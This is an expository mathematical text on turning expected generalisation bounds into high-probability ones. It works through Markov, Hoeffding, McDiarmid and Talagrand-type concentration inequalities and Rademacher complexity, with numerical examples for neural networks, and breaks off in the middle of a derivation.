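# From expected to high-probability generalisation bounds: concentration inequalities for learning with neural networks

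## What is the difference between an expected and a high-probability guarantee?

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a learned predictor's error on data outside its training set. An expected bound limits the average of this error over all random draws of the training sample. A high-probability bound limits the error itself for all but a small fraction δ of those draws. Concentration inequalities, which bound the probability that a random quantity lies far from its mean, can turn an expected bound into a high-probability one.

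### The learning problem

In supervised learning, a learner receives n training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each an input with its correct answer, for instance a photograph and the name of the animal in it. The examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution, and new data come from the same distribution. A predictor f maps inputs to answers, and a loss ℓ(f(x), y) scores each prediction. Take the loss to lie between 0 and 1. The simplest case is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of f is its average loss on new data, and the empirical risk is its average loss on the training examples:

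R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)],  R_n(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The distribution is unknown, so the learner cannot compute R(f) and instead looks for a predictor f with small empirical risk R_n(f). A predictor with the lowest empirical risk in a given class F is called an empirical risk minimiser (ERM).

For neural networks, F in this scheme is the set of functions that one architecture produces as its weights vary. A network alternates affine maps z ↦ Az + b with a fixed non-linear function, the activation, which acts on each coordinate separately. The weights are the entries of all the matrices A and vectors b. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, count (L − 2)W² + LW + Wd + 1 weights for a network with L ≥ 2 affine layers, hidden layers of width W, d inputs and one output. With L = 3, W = 100 and d = 10, the network has 11,301 weights.

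Write f̂ for the learned predictor, f⋆ for the predictor in F with the lowest risk, and R_min for the lowest risk that any predictor at all can reach. The excess risk of f̂ is its risk minus that of a stated reference, either R(f⋆) or R_min. Adding and subtracting the empirical risks splits it up:

R(f̂) − R_min = [R(f⋆) − R_min] + [R(f̂) − R_n(f̂)] + [R_n(f̂) − R_n(f⋆)] + [R_n(f⋆) − R(f⋆)].

The bracket R(f⋆) − R_min is the approximation error, the risk added by restricting the search to F. The difference R(f̂) − R_n(f̂) is the generalisation gap. This gap and the chance fluctuation R_n(f⋆) − R(f⋆) add up to the estimation error, which exists only because the sample is finite. The remaining bracket, R_n(f̂) − R_n(f⋆), is at most the optimisation error, the amount by which the empirical risk of f̂ exceeds the lowest empirical risk in F. For an ERM the optimisation error is zero.

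Expected and high-probability bounds already differ in how they treat the fluctuation R_n(f⋆) − R(f⋆). Rosasco's *Learning bounds for ERM* points out that this term has mean zero because f⋆ does not depend on the sample, so it drops out of an expected bound. On a particular sample it is generally non-zero, and a high-probability bound has to account for it.

### Averages over test points, samples and seeds

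The symbol E can refer to three different averages. One of them, the average over a new test point, is part of the definition of the risk R(f̂). Once training has finished, R(f̂) is a single unknown number, and both kinds of guarantee concern that number. Even a high-probability bound of 0.01 on the risk allows, on average, one wrong answer per hundred test points.

The two guarantees differ in whether they average over the training sample. A different draw of n examples would have produced a different f̂ with a different risk, so R(f̂) is a random variable. An expected guarantee bounds its mean, E[R(f̂)]. A high-probability guarantee gives a level ε(n, δ) that the excess risk exceeds with probability at most δ. In *No fast exponential deviation inequalities for the progressive mixture rule*, Audibert gives finance as a field in which the fluctuations matter as much as the mean, because a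 bank has to freeze more money when its possible losses are larger.

Training also involves random choices, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats the learned weights as random because of both the sample and the algorithm. Suppose that on every training sample, one random seed in a hundred leads to excess risk 1 and the rest lead to 0. The excess risk averaged over seeds is then 0.01 on every sample, yet one training run in a hundred produces a useless network. A claim about a single trained network therefore needs a probability over the sample and the seed together.

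Two learners can have the same expected excess risk but different high-probability guarantees. Suppose learner A has excess risk 0.01 on every sample, while learner B has excess risk 1 on 1% of samples and 0 on the rest. Both have mean 0.01, so any bound on expected excess risk that holds for one also holds for the other. At δ = 0.005, the best possible guarantee is 0.01 for A but 1 for B, because B's bad samples have probability 0.01 and the guarantee can fail on only half of them. B's bound is vacuous, meaning it is no better than the largest value the loss can take. At δ = 0.02, B has the better guarantee, 0, while A's is still 0.01.

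### From the mean to the tail

Markov's inequality turns any bound on a mean into a bound on a tail. For a non-negative random variable X and any t > 0,

Pr(X ≥ t) ≤ E[X]/t.

The proof uses the indicator of the event X ≥ t, which is 1 when X is at least t and 0 otherwise. This indicator never exceeds X/t, so taking means of both sides gives the result. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, also writes the result in terms of δ: X is at least E[X]/δ with probability at most δ. Mey (2020), in *A Note on High-Probability versus In-Expectation Guarantees of Generalization Bounds*, applies this to excess risk, which turns a bound in expectation into a high-probability bound that is larger by a factor of 1/δ.

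| δ | Best guarantee for A | Best guarantee for B | Markov, from the mean 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |

The inequality is very loose for A but exact for B at t = 1, where both sides equal 0.01. If we know only the mean, we can't improve on the factor 1/δ, because the learner might be B.

The proof uses X ≥ 0, but excess risk can be negative. It is non-negative in Mey's setting, as Mey states, because f̂ belongs to F and so cannot have lower risk than f⋆. An improper learner may return a predictor outside F, such as an average of several members, and this predictor may have lower risk than f⋆. For example, if a learner's excess risk over f⋆ is +0.5 on half of all samples and −0.5 on the other half, its mean excess risk is 0. Applying Markov's inequality while ignoring the non-negativity condition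 would then give a bound of 0 at every δ, even though the excess risk is 0.5 half of the time. Van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi (2023) warn in *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors* that even a constant-probability bound can be hard to establish for such learners, and Audibert proved that a standard averaging rule performs well only in expectation.

Measuring excess risk against R_min makes it non-negative again, because no predictor has risk below R_min, but Markov's inequality then multiplies the approximation error by 1/δ too. With approximation error 0.05, mean excess over f⋆ of 0.001 and δ = 0.005, the bound is 0.051/0.005 = 10.2. If the learner always outputs a predictor in F, we can apply Markov's inequality to the excess over f⋆ alone and add the approximation error afterwards, which gives 0.001/0.005 + 0.05 = 0.25.

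More information about X buys a better dependence on δ. Mey records a general form of Markov's inequality in which any increasing non-negative function φ may act on both sides: Pr(X ≥ t) ≤ E[φ(X)]/φ(t). With φ(x) = x^q this becomes

Pr(X ≥ t) ≤ E[X^q]/t^q.

Write ‖X‖_q for E[X^q]^(1/q). Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives t = ‖X‖_q · δ^(−1/q). The choice q = log(1/δ), with the natural logarithm, makes δ^(−1/q) equal to the constant e = 2.718…, so that

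X ≤ e · ‖X‖_q with probability at least 1 − δ, for q = log(1/δ).

How the guarantee depends on δ is now determined entirely by how fast the moments grow. If ‖X‖_q ≤ a + bq for every q ≥ 1, the guarantee for δ ≤ 1/e is e(a + b log(1/δ)), which grows logarithmically in 1/δ, whereas the guarantee from the mean alone grows linearly. The higher moments also distinguish the two learners, which the mean does not. At δ = 0.005, q is about 5.3. Learner A has ‖X‖_q = 0.01 and a guarantee of 0.027. Learner B has ‖X‖_q = 0.01^(1/5.3), about 0.42, and its guarantee of 1.14 is necessarily vacuous.

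### From the tail back to the mean

The reverse direction is easier. Suppose that X exceeds a + b log(1/δ) with probability at most δ, for every δ between 0 and 1. Then E[X] ≤ a + b. To see this, note that X is at most a plus the positive part of X − a, and that the mean of a non-negative variable is the integral of its tail:

E[X] ≤ a + ∫₀^∞ Pr(X > a + t) dt.

Setting t = b log(1/δ) gives δ = e^(−t/b), so the integrand is at most e^(−t/b), which integrates to b. X may be negative, so the argument also covers improper learners. Audibert proves a version for powers of the logarithm in the same way. Because an expected bound follows so easily from a high-probability one, *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition* (2022) describes sharp high-probability bounds as typically harder to obtain.

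The argument depends on the guarantee holding for every δ. Mey uses a single δ at a time. If the excess risk never exceeds u and exceeds ε with probability at most δ, its mean is at most ε + (u − ε)δ. For a guarantee of the form 1/(δn), the best choice of δ bounds the mean by about 2√(u/n). Mey leaves open whether the slower rate, 1/√n instead of 1/n, is an artefact of the proof. It is for bounded losses, because integrating the tail over all δ bounds the mean by (1 + log(un))/n. With u = 1 and n = 10,000, this bound is about 0.001, compared with 0.02 from the single-δ argument.

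### One fixed predictor, and finitely many

For a predictor f chosen before the data arrive, R_n(f) is an average of n independent terms with mean R(f). Hoeffding's inequality states that

Pr(R(f) − R_n(f) ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Seldin derives it from Markov's inequality with an exponential φ. Apply Markov to exp(λn(R(f) − R_n(f))) for some λ > 0. Independence turns the mean of this exponential into a product of n factors, and each factor is at most exp(λ²/8) when losses lie in [0, 1]. The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε), and λ = 4ε makes this smallest. Solving for ε gives the usual form: with probability at least 1 − δ,

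R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.005, the added term is 0.016. Making δ ten times smaller raises the term only to 0.019, whereas a bound from Markov's inequality would become ten times larger.

Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance v of the loss of f. In Seldin's version, for losses in [0, 1], with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + √(2v log(1/δ)/n) + log(1/δ)/(3n).

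At the largest possible variance, v = 1/4, the square root equals Hoeffding's term, so the bound is no tighter than Hoeffding's. For a classifier that errs on 1% of inputs, v is about 0.01, and the added terms total 0.0034, compared with 0.016 in Hoeffding's bound. As v approaches zero, the bound shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

For a class of N predictors, the union bound says that the probability of at least one bad event is at most the sum of their probabilities. Giving each predictor a failure probability of δ/N yields, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all N predictors at once,

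R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + √(log(N/δ)/(2n)).

With a million predictors, the added term rises only from 0.016 to 0.031, because it depends on N only through log N. The increase is much larger for neural networks. If each of the 11,301 weights above is stored in 32 bits, the class is finite but has 2^361,632 members, and the added term is about 3.5. If the weights are real-valued, the class is infinite and the formula does not apply.

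### Why the learned predictor needs the supremum

Hoeffding's inequality can't be applied directly to f̂, because f̂ depends on all n examples and the losses ℓ(f̂(xᵢ), yᵢ) are therefore no longer independent draws with mean R(f̂). Seldin compares learning to choosing an archer for a competition after watching each candidate take one trial shot. If 300 poor archers each have a 1% chance of hitting the bull's-eye, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them hits it, and the selector then chooses a poor archer because of one lucky shot.

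In an extreme case, the labels are fair coin flips, no input repeats, and F contains every function. A learner that memorises the training labels then has R_n(f̂) = 0 and R(f̂) = 1/2, a gap of 1/2 on every sample. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each fixed f in F. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains that each f has its own set of bad samples, on which the inequality fails. This set has probability at most δ, but the inequality does not determine which samples are in it, so every sample can be bad for the predictor that the learner picks from it.

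*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that Hoeffding's inequality does apply to a predictor trained on a separate, independent sample, which justifies testing on held-out examples. However, those examples cannot be used for training, and the resulting bound does not explain why the network generalises.

A bound from the training data alone has to hold for every predictor the learner might choose. Rosasco defines the empirical process as the collection of differences R(f) − R_n(f), one for each f in the class. Its supremum is the largest of them:

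Z = sup over f in F of (R(f) − R_n(f)).

Whatever rule selects f̂ from F, its generalisation gap is at most Z on every sample. The union bound above was a bound on Z for a finite class. For an ERM, R_n(f̂) ≤ R_n(f⋆), and the decomposition of the excess risk gives

R(f̂) − R(f⋆) ≤ Z + [R_n(f⋆) − R(f⋆)],

where Hoeffding's inequality handles the bracket, since f⋆ is fixed.

Z depends on the sample and the class, not on the learner, so concentration of Z around its mean differs from concentration of R(f̂). Let F consist of two predictors, g, which is always right, and h, which is always wrong. Both have empirical risk equal to their risk on every sample, so Z is always 0 and concentrates perfectly. Learner B can be built from this class by returning h when the first input falls in some region of probability 1%, and g otherwise. Z bounds the gap between B's risk and its training error, and this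 gap is zero even on the bad samples, because B's training error there is also 1. An ERM would never return h, and its risk is tied to Z because its empirical risk is low.

Even for an ERM, the expected excess risk may be small for reasons unrelated to Z. Suppose E[Z] = 0.1 and Z stays within 0.02 of its mean except with probability δ = 0.005. The generalisation gap is then at most 0.12, except with probability at most δ. Suppose also that a separate argument, such as one based on how little the output changes when a single example changes, bounds the mean excess risk by 0.001. Concentration of Z does not turn this 0.001 into a high-probability bound, and Markov's inequality gives a bound of only 0.2 at the same δ. If the expected bound had come from E[Z] instead, controlling the gap with high probability would have added only 0.02.

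## How does the bounded-differences inequality upgrade an expected uniform bound?

For losses between 0 and 1, a single training example has little influence on the supremum Z, which is enough to keep Z close to its mean. With n = 10,000, Z exceeds E[Z] by more than 0.017 with probability at most 1/200, whatever the class F. Adding a small term to an upper bound on E[Z] therefore gives a high-probability bound on Z.

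### Changing one example

Write zᵢ for the example (xᵢ, yᵢ), and replace one of the n examples by a different one. For every predictor f, the risk R(f) stays the same, while R_n(f), an average of n losses in [0, 1], changes by at most 1/n. Let R′_n and Z′ denote the empirical risk and the supremum on the altered sample. Then, for every f in F,

R(f) − R_n(f) ≤ R(f) − R′_n(f) + 1/n ≤ Z′ + 1/n.

The right-hand side does not depend on f, so Z ≤ Z′ + 1/n. Exchanging the two samples gives Z′ ≤ Z + 1/n. The argument holds even if the predictor with the largest gap differs between the samples or F is infinite.

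McDiarmid's inequality, which also goes by the name of the bounded-differences inequality, applies to any function Φ of n independent variables z₁, …, zₙ with this property. If changing zᵢ alone never changes Φ by more than cᵢ, then for every t > 0

Pr(Φ − E[Φ] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/(c₁² + … + cₙ²)),

and the same bound holds for Pr(E[Φ] − Φ ≥ t). For Φ = Z, every cᵢ is 1/n, so the squares add up to 1/n and the bound is exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

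Z ≤ E[Z] + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

The added term is the same as in Hoeffding's bound for one fixed predictor, and the size of the class affects the bound only through E[Z]. If the losses lie in an interval of width M instead of 1, then cᵢ = M/n and the added term is multiplied by M, as *Bounding deviations with Rademacher averages* shows.

E[Z] is well defined only if the supremum Z is measurable. This can fail when the class is uncountable, as it is for a network with real-valued weights. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, gave a computer-checked proof of every step from E[Z] to the high-probability bound, for the supremum of |R(f) − R_n(f)|. They assume that the loss varies continuously with the parameters, which lets them take the supremum over a countable dense set, such as all rational weights. The zero-one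 loss does not meet this condition because it jumps as the weights vary.

### Revealing the examples one at a time

Yufei Zhao, in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*, proves McDiarmid's inequality by tracking how the forecast of Φ changes as the variables become known. Let

Vᵢ = E[Φ | z₁, …, zᵢ]

be the mean of Φ when the first i variables are known and the rest are still random. Then V₀ = E[Φ] and Vₙ = Φ. This sequence is the Doob martingale of Φ. A martingale is a sequence whose next value, given everything so far, has a mean equal to the current value. The deviation Φ − E[Φ] is the sum of the n steps Vᵢ − Vᵢ₋₁, and each step has mean zero given the past.

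Given z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, each step Vᵢ also lies in an interval of length cᵢ. The later variables are independent of zᵢ, so their distribution is the same whatever value zᵢ takes. Changing zᵢ therefore changes Vᵢ by an average of differences in Φ, none of which exceeds cᵢ.

Hoeffding's lemma turns the length of the interval into a bound on an exponential. If X has mean zero and lies in an interval of length c, then for every λ

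E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²c²/8).

The proof uses convexity. On the interval, the exponential lies below the straight line that joins its end points. The mean of that line is an explicit function of λc, and its logarithm has value 0 and slope 0 at λc = 0 and second derivative at most 1/4. Applying the lemma to the last step, given the first n − 1 variables, then to the step before it, and so on down to the first, yields

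E[exp(λ(Φ − E[Φ]))] ≤ exp(λ²(c₁² + … + cₙ²)/8).

Markov's inequality for the exponential, with λ = 4t/(c₁² + … + cₙ²), completes the proof.

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality is the corresponding result for general martingales. In its usual form, if |Vᵢ − Vᵢ₋₁| ≤ cᵢ for every i, then the deviation reaches t with probability at most exp(−t²/(2(c₁² + … + cₙ²))). The exponent is four times smaller than McDiarmid's because each difference can lie anywhere in an interval of length 2cᵢ, rather than cᵢ. For Z, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, using this form would double the added term from 0.015 to 0.030.

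We can't repair this by assuming |Vᵢ − Vᵢ₋₁| ≤ cᵢ/2, because, as *RUBRIC* (2026) points out, bounded differences don't imply it. Let F contain a single classifier that errs on 1% of inputs. Then Vᵢ − Vᵢ₋₁ is 0.01/n if the classifier is correct on the i-th example and −0.99/n if it errs. These values span an interval of length cᵢ = 1/n, but the second is larger in magnitude than cᵢ/2.

This proof does not give the value of E[Φ]. Zhao's example is the chromatic number of a random graph, the smallest number of colours needed to give neighbouring vertices different colours. Shamir and Spencer proved in 1987 that for a graph with m vertices this number stays within order √m of its mean, before anyone knew where the mean was. The mean of Z also requires a separate argument.

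### Bounding the mean with random signs

Let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2, and independent of the sample S. For a class G of real-valued functions, define

Rad_S(G) = E_σ[sup over g in G of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(zᵢ)],  Rad_n(G) = E[Rad_S(G)].

The empirical Rademacher complexity Rad_S averages over the random signs with the sample held fixed. The population version Rad_n also averages over the sample. Both measure how well the best function in the class can match random signs.

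The relevant class for Z is the loss class ℓ∘F, whose members are the functions ℓ_f(x, y) = ℓ(f(x), y) for f in F. Symmetrisation is the inequality

E[Z] ≤ 2 Rad_n(ℓ∘F).

Its proof introduces a second, imaginary sample z′₁, …, z′ₙ from the same distribution, the ghost sample. R(f) is the mean of the empirical risk on the ghost sample, and the supremum of a mean is at most the mean of the supremum, so

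E[Z] ≤ E[sup over f of (1/n) Σᵢ (ℓ_f(z′ᵢ) − ℓ_f(zᵢ))].

Swapping zᵢ with z′ᵢ leaves their joint distribution unchanged but reverses the sign of the i-th term, so we can multiply each term by σᵢ without changing the expected supremum. The supremum of the resulting sum is at most the supremum of its ghost-sample part plus that of its original-sample part, and each of these has mean Rad_n(ℓ∘F).

A class with one function has complexity 0, because the signs average to zero. In the earlier memorisation example, the labels are coin flips and F contains every function, so some predictor has loss 1 exactly where σᵢ = +1 and loss 0 elsewhere. The complexity is therefore the average share of plus signs, which is 1/2. Symmetrisation gives E[Z] ≤ 1, but Z is 1/2 on every sample, so the bound is twice the true value.

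The bound is loose in a different way for a class of two predictors, g, which is always right, and h, which is always wrong. Z is always 0 for this class, but the supremum in Rad_S is attained at h whenever plus signs outnumber minus signs, so the complexity is about 0.4/√n, or 0.004 at n = 10,000. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) credits symmetrisation to Giné and Zinn (1984) and notes that a corresponding lower bound exists. For the supremum of |R(f) − R_n(f)|, the upper and lower bounds differ by at most a constant factor and a term of order 1/√n.

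Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, define Rademacher complexity differently, with absolute values around the sum and 2/n in place of 1/n. Their complexity is therefore at least twice as large as the one above, and their version of symmetrisation has no factor of 2.

### From the loss to the predictor

Rad_n(ℓ∘F) mixes the loss with the network. The contraction lemma separates them. Suppose that F consists of real-valued predictors and that the loss is L-Lipschitz in the prediction, meaning that changing the prediction by a changes the loss by at most L·|a|. Then

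Rad_S(ℓ∘F) ≤ L · Rad_S(F).

The proof replaces the loss by the prediction one example at a time. Fix σ₂, …, σₙ and write A(f) for the sum of the terms σᵢ ℓ_f(zᵢ) with i ≥ 2. Averaging over σ₁ = ±1 gives

½ sup over f, f′ of [A(f) + A(f′) + ℓ_f(z₁) − ℓ_f′(z₁)] ≤ ½ sup over f, f′ of [A(f) + A(f′) + L·|f(x₁) − f′(x₁)|].

Swapping f and f′ leaves A(f) + A(f′) unchanged, so we can drop the absolute value. This leaves the average over σ₁ of sup over f of [A(f) + σ₁·L·f(x₁)], where L·f(x₁) replaces the loss. Repeating the step for the other examples proves the lemma.

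This exchange does not carry over directly when the complexity is defined with absolute values. Bartlett and Mendelson then have 2L where the lemma above has L, using an inequality from Ledoux and Talagrand. *Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks* (2018) notes that Meir and Zhang (2003) drop this factor of 2.

For squared loss with predictions and labels in [0, 1], the Lipschitz constant L is 2. The zero-one loss is not Lipschitz, because an arbitrarily small change in a network's output can flip the predicted class. The usual remedy is to bound it from above by a Lipschitz loss, such as the ramp loss. With labels ±1 and a real-valued output f(x), the ramp loss is 1 when y·f(x) ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at y·f(x) = ρ, and stays at 0 beyond, so L = 1/ρ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of every f in F is at most its average ramp loss on the sample plus (2/ρ) Rad_n(F)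 + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)). A larger ρ shrinks the complexity term but raises the average ramp loss, because it penalises correct predictions with small margins more heavily.

Linear predictors provide a case that we can compute by hand. Let f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ with ‖w‖ ≤ 5 and ‖x‖ ≤ 1, and let the loss be min(1, |f(x) − y|), so that L = 1. For given signs, the best w points along the vector Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ, and the supremum is (5/n)·‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖. The mean square of this norm is Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖², because σᵢσⱼ has mean zero for i ≠ j. Hence

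Rad_S(F) ≤ (5/n)·√(Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²) ≤ 5/√n.

At n = 10,000, the complexity is at most 0.05 and E[Z] is at most 0.1. Bounding the complexity of neural networks takes a longer calculation, but the result enters the bound on E[Z] in the same place.

### The excess risk of an empirical risk minimiser

Taking means in the earlier bound Z + [R_n(f⋆) − R(f⋆)] on the excess risk of an ERM removes the bracket and gives

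E[R(f̂)] − R(f⋆) ≤ E[Z] ≤ 2 Rad_n(ℓ∘F).

Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia (2023) derive the first inequality in this way. To upgrade the result, allow a failure probability of δ/2 for each part. McDiarmid's inequality controls Z, and Hoeffding's controls the bracket. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f̂) − R(f⋆) ≤ 2 Rad_n(ℓ∘F) + 2√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

If training stops short of the minimum, the optimisation error joins the right-hand side. For the excess over R_min, so does the approximation error.

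The course chapter *Rademacher complexity* obtains 4 Rad_n with the same confidence term, because it also bounds the fluctuation of f⋆ by a supremum over the class and so counts the complexity twice. Applying McDiarmid's inequality once to the whole sum Z + R_n(f⋆) − R(f⋆) gives a slightly tighter bound. The sum has mean E[Z], and replacing one example changes it by at most 2/n, so log(1/δ) replaces log(2/δ).

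The next table uses the linear example, where n = 10,000 and 2 Rad_n(ℓ∘F) ≤ 0.1. The last column applies Markov's inequality to the excess risk, which has mean at most 0.1, rather than to Z, because Z can be negative.

| δ | Added to E[Z] in the bound on Z | ERM excess risk, by McDiarmid and Hoeffding | ERM excess risk, by Markov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.127 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.133 | 10 |
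| 0.000001 | 0.026 | 0.154 | 100,000 |

Between the last two rows, the term added to E[Z] grows only by a factor of √3. Markov's bound is vacuous in every row. For it to reach 0.133 at δ = 0.01, E[Z] would have to be 0.00133. Because the complexity shrinks like 1/√n, that would take about 57 million examples instead of 10,000.

### Measuring the complexity on the observed sample

Rad_n depends on the unknown distribution, but Rad_S does not. Changing one example changes Rad_S(ℓ∘F) by at most 1/n, for the same reason as with Z, so McDiarmid's inequality applies again: Rad_n exceeds Rad_S by more than √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ/2. The symmetrisation bound contains this complexity twice, and the deviation of Z contributes one more such term. With probability at least 1 − δ,

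Z ≤ 2 Rad_S(ℓ∘F) + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* states both versions. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, replacing the expected complexity with the observed one raises the confidence term from 0.015 to 0.049, but the observed complexity can be small enough to more than offset this increase. Suppose the inputs in the linear example all turn out to have norm 0.5, although the only prior guarantee was ‖x‖ ≤ 1. Then 2 Rad_S is at most 0.05 and the bound on Z is 0.099, compared with 0.115 using the worst-case norm.

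In principle we can estimate the complexity by simulation, and Bartlett and Mendelson show that one sample and one draw of the signs are enough for an accurate estimate. But each draw requires the exact maximum of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ ℓ_f(zᵢ) over the class, which they describe as hard to compute for interesting classes. For a network, this means finding the weights that best fit the random signs. An optimiser that stops at a worse fit underestimates the complexity, so the result is no longer a valid bound. Theorists therefore usually bound Rad_S with a formula, as in the linear example.

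### The missing variance

The confidence term shrinks like 1/√n for every class, so the upgrade does not change the rate when E[Z] is also of order 1/√n, as in the linear example. When the expected excess risk is of order 1/n or smaller, the added confidence term slows the rate to 1/√n.

Let F contain two classifiers, g, which is always right, and h, which errs on 1% of inputs. An ERM can return h only if h makes no mistake on the sample, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. With 459 examples this probability is below 0.01, so the excess risk is zero with probability at least 99%. At n = 10,000 the probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, but the general bound at δ = 0.01 is still at least 0.033. This is more than three times the excess risk of h, so the bound does not rule out h. Even if we ignore the complexity term, the confidence term alone falls below 0.01 only at about 106,000 examples.

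The reason is that Hoeffding's lemma uses only the length of the interval containing each martingale step, not how the step is distributed within it. For h, a step has a standard deviation of about 0.1/n in an interval of length 1/n. Jiao and colleagues make the same point about excess risk. When a predictor is close to the best one, the difference between their losses may have very small variance, which McDiarmid's inequality does not use. Talagrand's inequality does use the variance, but substituting it for McDiarmid's is not enough to reach the rate 1/n, because E[Z], which covers good and bad predictors alike, is usually still of order 1/√n.

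## What does Talagrand's inequality add when the variance is small?

Talagrand's inequality uses the variance of the losses to bound the fluctuations of the supremum Z. If every loss in the class has variance at most 0.01, E[Z] = 0.001, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, it adds 0.0035 to E[Z], while McDiarmid's inequality adds 0.0152.

Michel Talagrand's name is attached to several results, four of which *Four Talagrand inequalities under the same umbrella* (2019) brings together. For suprema of empirical processes, the version with the sharpest upper tail comes from Bousquet (2002), in *A Bennett concentration inequality and its application to suprema of empirical processes*. Write d_f(z) = R(f) − ℓ_f(z), so that every d_f has mean zero and Z is the supremum of (1/n) Σᵢ d_f(zᵢ) over the class. Suppose that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that no d_f exceeds b, and that every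 d_f has variance at most σ². Then, for every t > 0, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

Z ≤ E[Z] + √(2t(σ² + 2b·E[Z])/n) + bt/(3n).

Setting t = log(1/δ) gives failure probability δ. For losses in [0, 1] we can always take b = 1, because d_f ≤ R(f) ≤ 1. As before, the supremum must be over a countable class, such as networks with rational weights. Unbounded functions and dependent data need other inequalities, such as those in *A tail inequality for suprema of unbounded empirical processes* (2007).

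### What each term measures

If F contains a single predictor, E[Z] is zero and the bound reduces to Bernstein's inequality. The term √(2tσ²/n) then matches the Gaussian tail bound. An average of n independent terms has standard deviation at most σ/√n and is approximately normal for large n. A normal variable exceeds its mean by √(2t) standard deviations with probability at most e^(−t).

The term bt/(3n) is the Poisson part, which covers rare events. Suppose a function is close to 1 on an event of probability 2 × 10⁻⁶ and close to 0 otherwise. Its variance is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, so at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01 the Gaussian part is only 0.00004. But the event occurs at least once in about 2% of samples, and a single occurrence raises the average to 0.0001. The Poisson part is 0.00015, which is large enough to cover this increase.

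The term 2b·E[Z] is necessary because the supremum can fluctuate substantially even when every function has small variance. Suppose that 10% of inputs fall in a certain region, which we divide into a billion equally likely cells. Let F consist of all classifiers that are right on at most 10,000 of these cells and wrong everywhere else. Every classifier in F has an error rate of at least 0.999999, so its loss has variance at most 10⁻⁶. Yet for any sample of 10,000 examples, F contains a classifier that is right on exactly the cells that the sample hits. Z is therefore almost exactly the share of examples in the region, which has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.003. In one sample out of a hundred, Z exceeds its mean by about 0.007 or more. The formula gives a bound of 0.0137 on this excess, but it would give only 0.00018 without the E[Z] term under the square root.

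In this example the maximising classifier depends on the sample, and its losses on the sample are very different from its losses on new data. The variance σ² describes only new data. Klein and Rio (2005), in *Concentration around the mean for maxima of empirical processes*, show that for functions between −b and b the variance of Z is at most (σ² + 2b·E[Z])/n. Multiplying this bound by 2t gives the quantity under the square root.

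### The comparison with McDiarmid's inequality

For δ = 0.01, t = log 100 = 4.605. With n = 10,000, b = 1, σ² = 0.01 and E[Z] = 0.001, the square root is √(9.21 × 0.012/10,000) = 0.0033 and the Poisson part is 0.00015, for a total of 0.0035. For McDiarmid's term to be this small, n would have to be about 190,000.

| σ² | E[Z] | Added by Bousquet's inequality | Added by McDiarmid's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
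| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.0152 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0035 | 0.0152 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0141 | 0.0152 |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.0154 | 0.0152 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.0205 | 0.0152 |

Apart from the small Poisson part, the variance helps only if σ² + 2E[Z] is below 1/4, so a small σ² is not enough. In the third row, E[Z] = 0.1 removes nearly all of the gain.

The last two rows use the largest possible variance, 1/4, and there McDiarmid's inequality is better. A class of neural networks easily reaches this variance. A network whose last weight matrix is zero gives the same answer for every input, so with two equally frequent labels it errs half of the time and its zero-one loss has variance 1/4. If F contains this network, then σ² = 1/4, however accurate the trained network is. To benefit from a small variance, we have to apply the inequality to a smaller set of predictors near the best one, which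 is the purpose of localisation.

When every predictor in the class has small variance, Talagrand's inequality can give a much tighter bound than McDiarmid's. The earlier class contains g, which is always right, and h, which errs on 1% of inputs. An ERM can return h only if Z = 0.01. The variable d_h never exceeds 0.01 and has variance 0.0099, while E[Z] is about 0.04/√n. By Bousquet's inequality, about 1,200 examples are enough to keep Z below 0.01, and so rule out h, with probability 99%. McDiarmid's inequality, applied to Z in the same way, needs about 24,000. The exact calculation in the previous section needed only 459, so Bousquet's bound is still loose.

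### Separating the mean from the variance

The mean E[Z] appears both outside and inside the square root. To separate it from σ², use √(x + y) ≤ √x + √y and then 2√(xy) ≤ εx + y/ε, which holds for every ε > 0:

√(4bt·E[Z]/n) = 2√(E[Z] · bt/n) ≤ ε·E[Z] + bt/(εn).

With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), therefore,

Z ≤ (1 + ε)·E[Z] + σ√(2t/n) + (1/3 + 1/ε)·bt/n.

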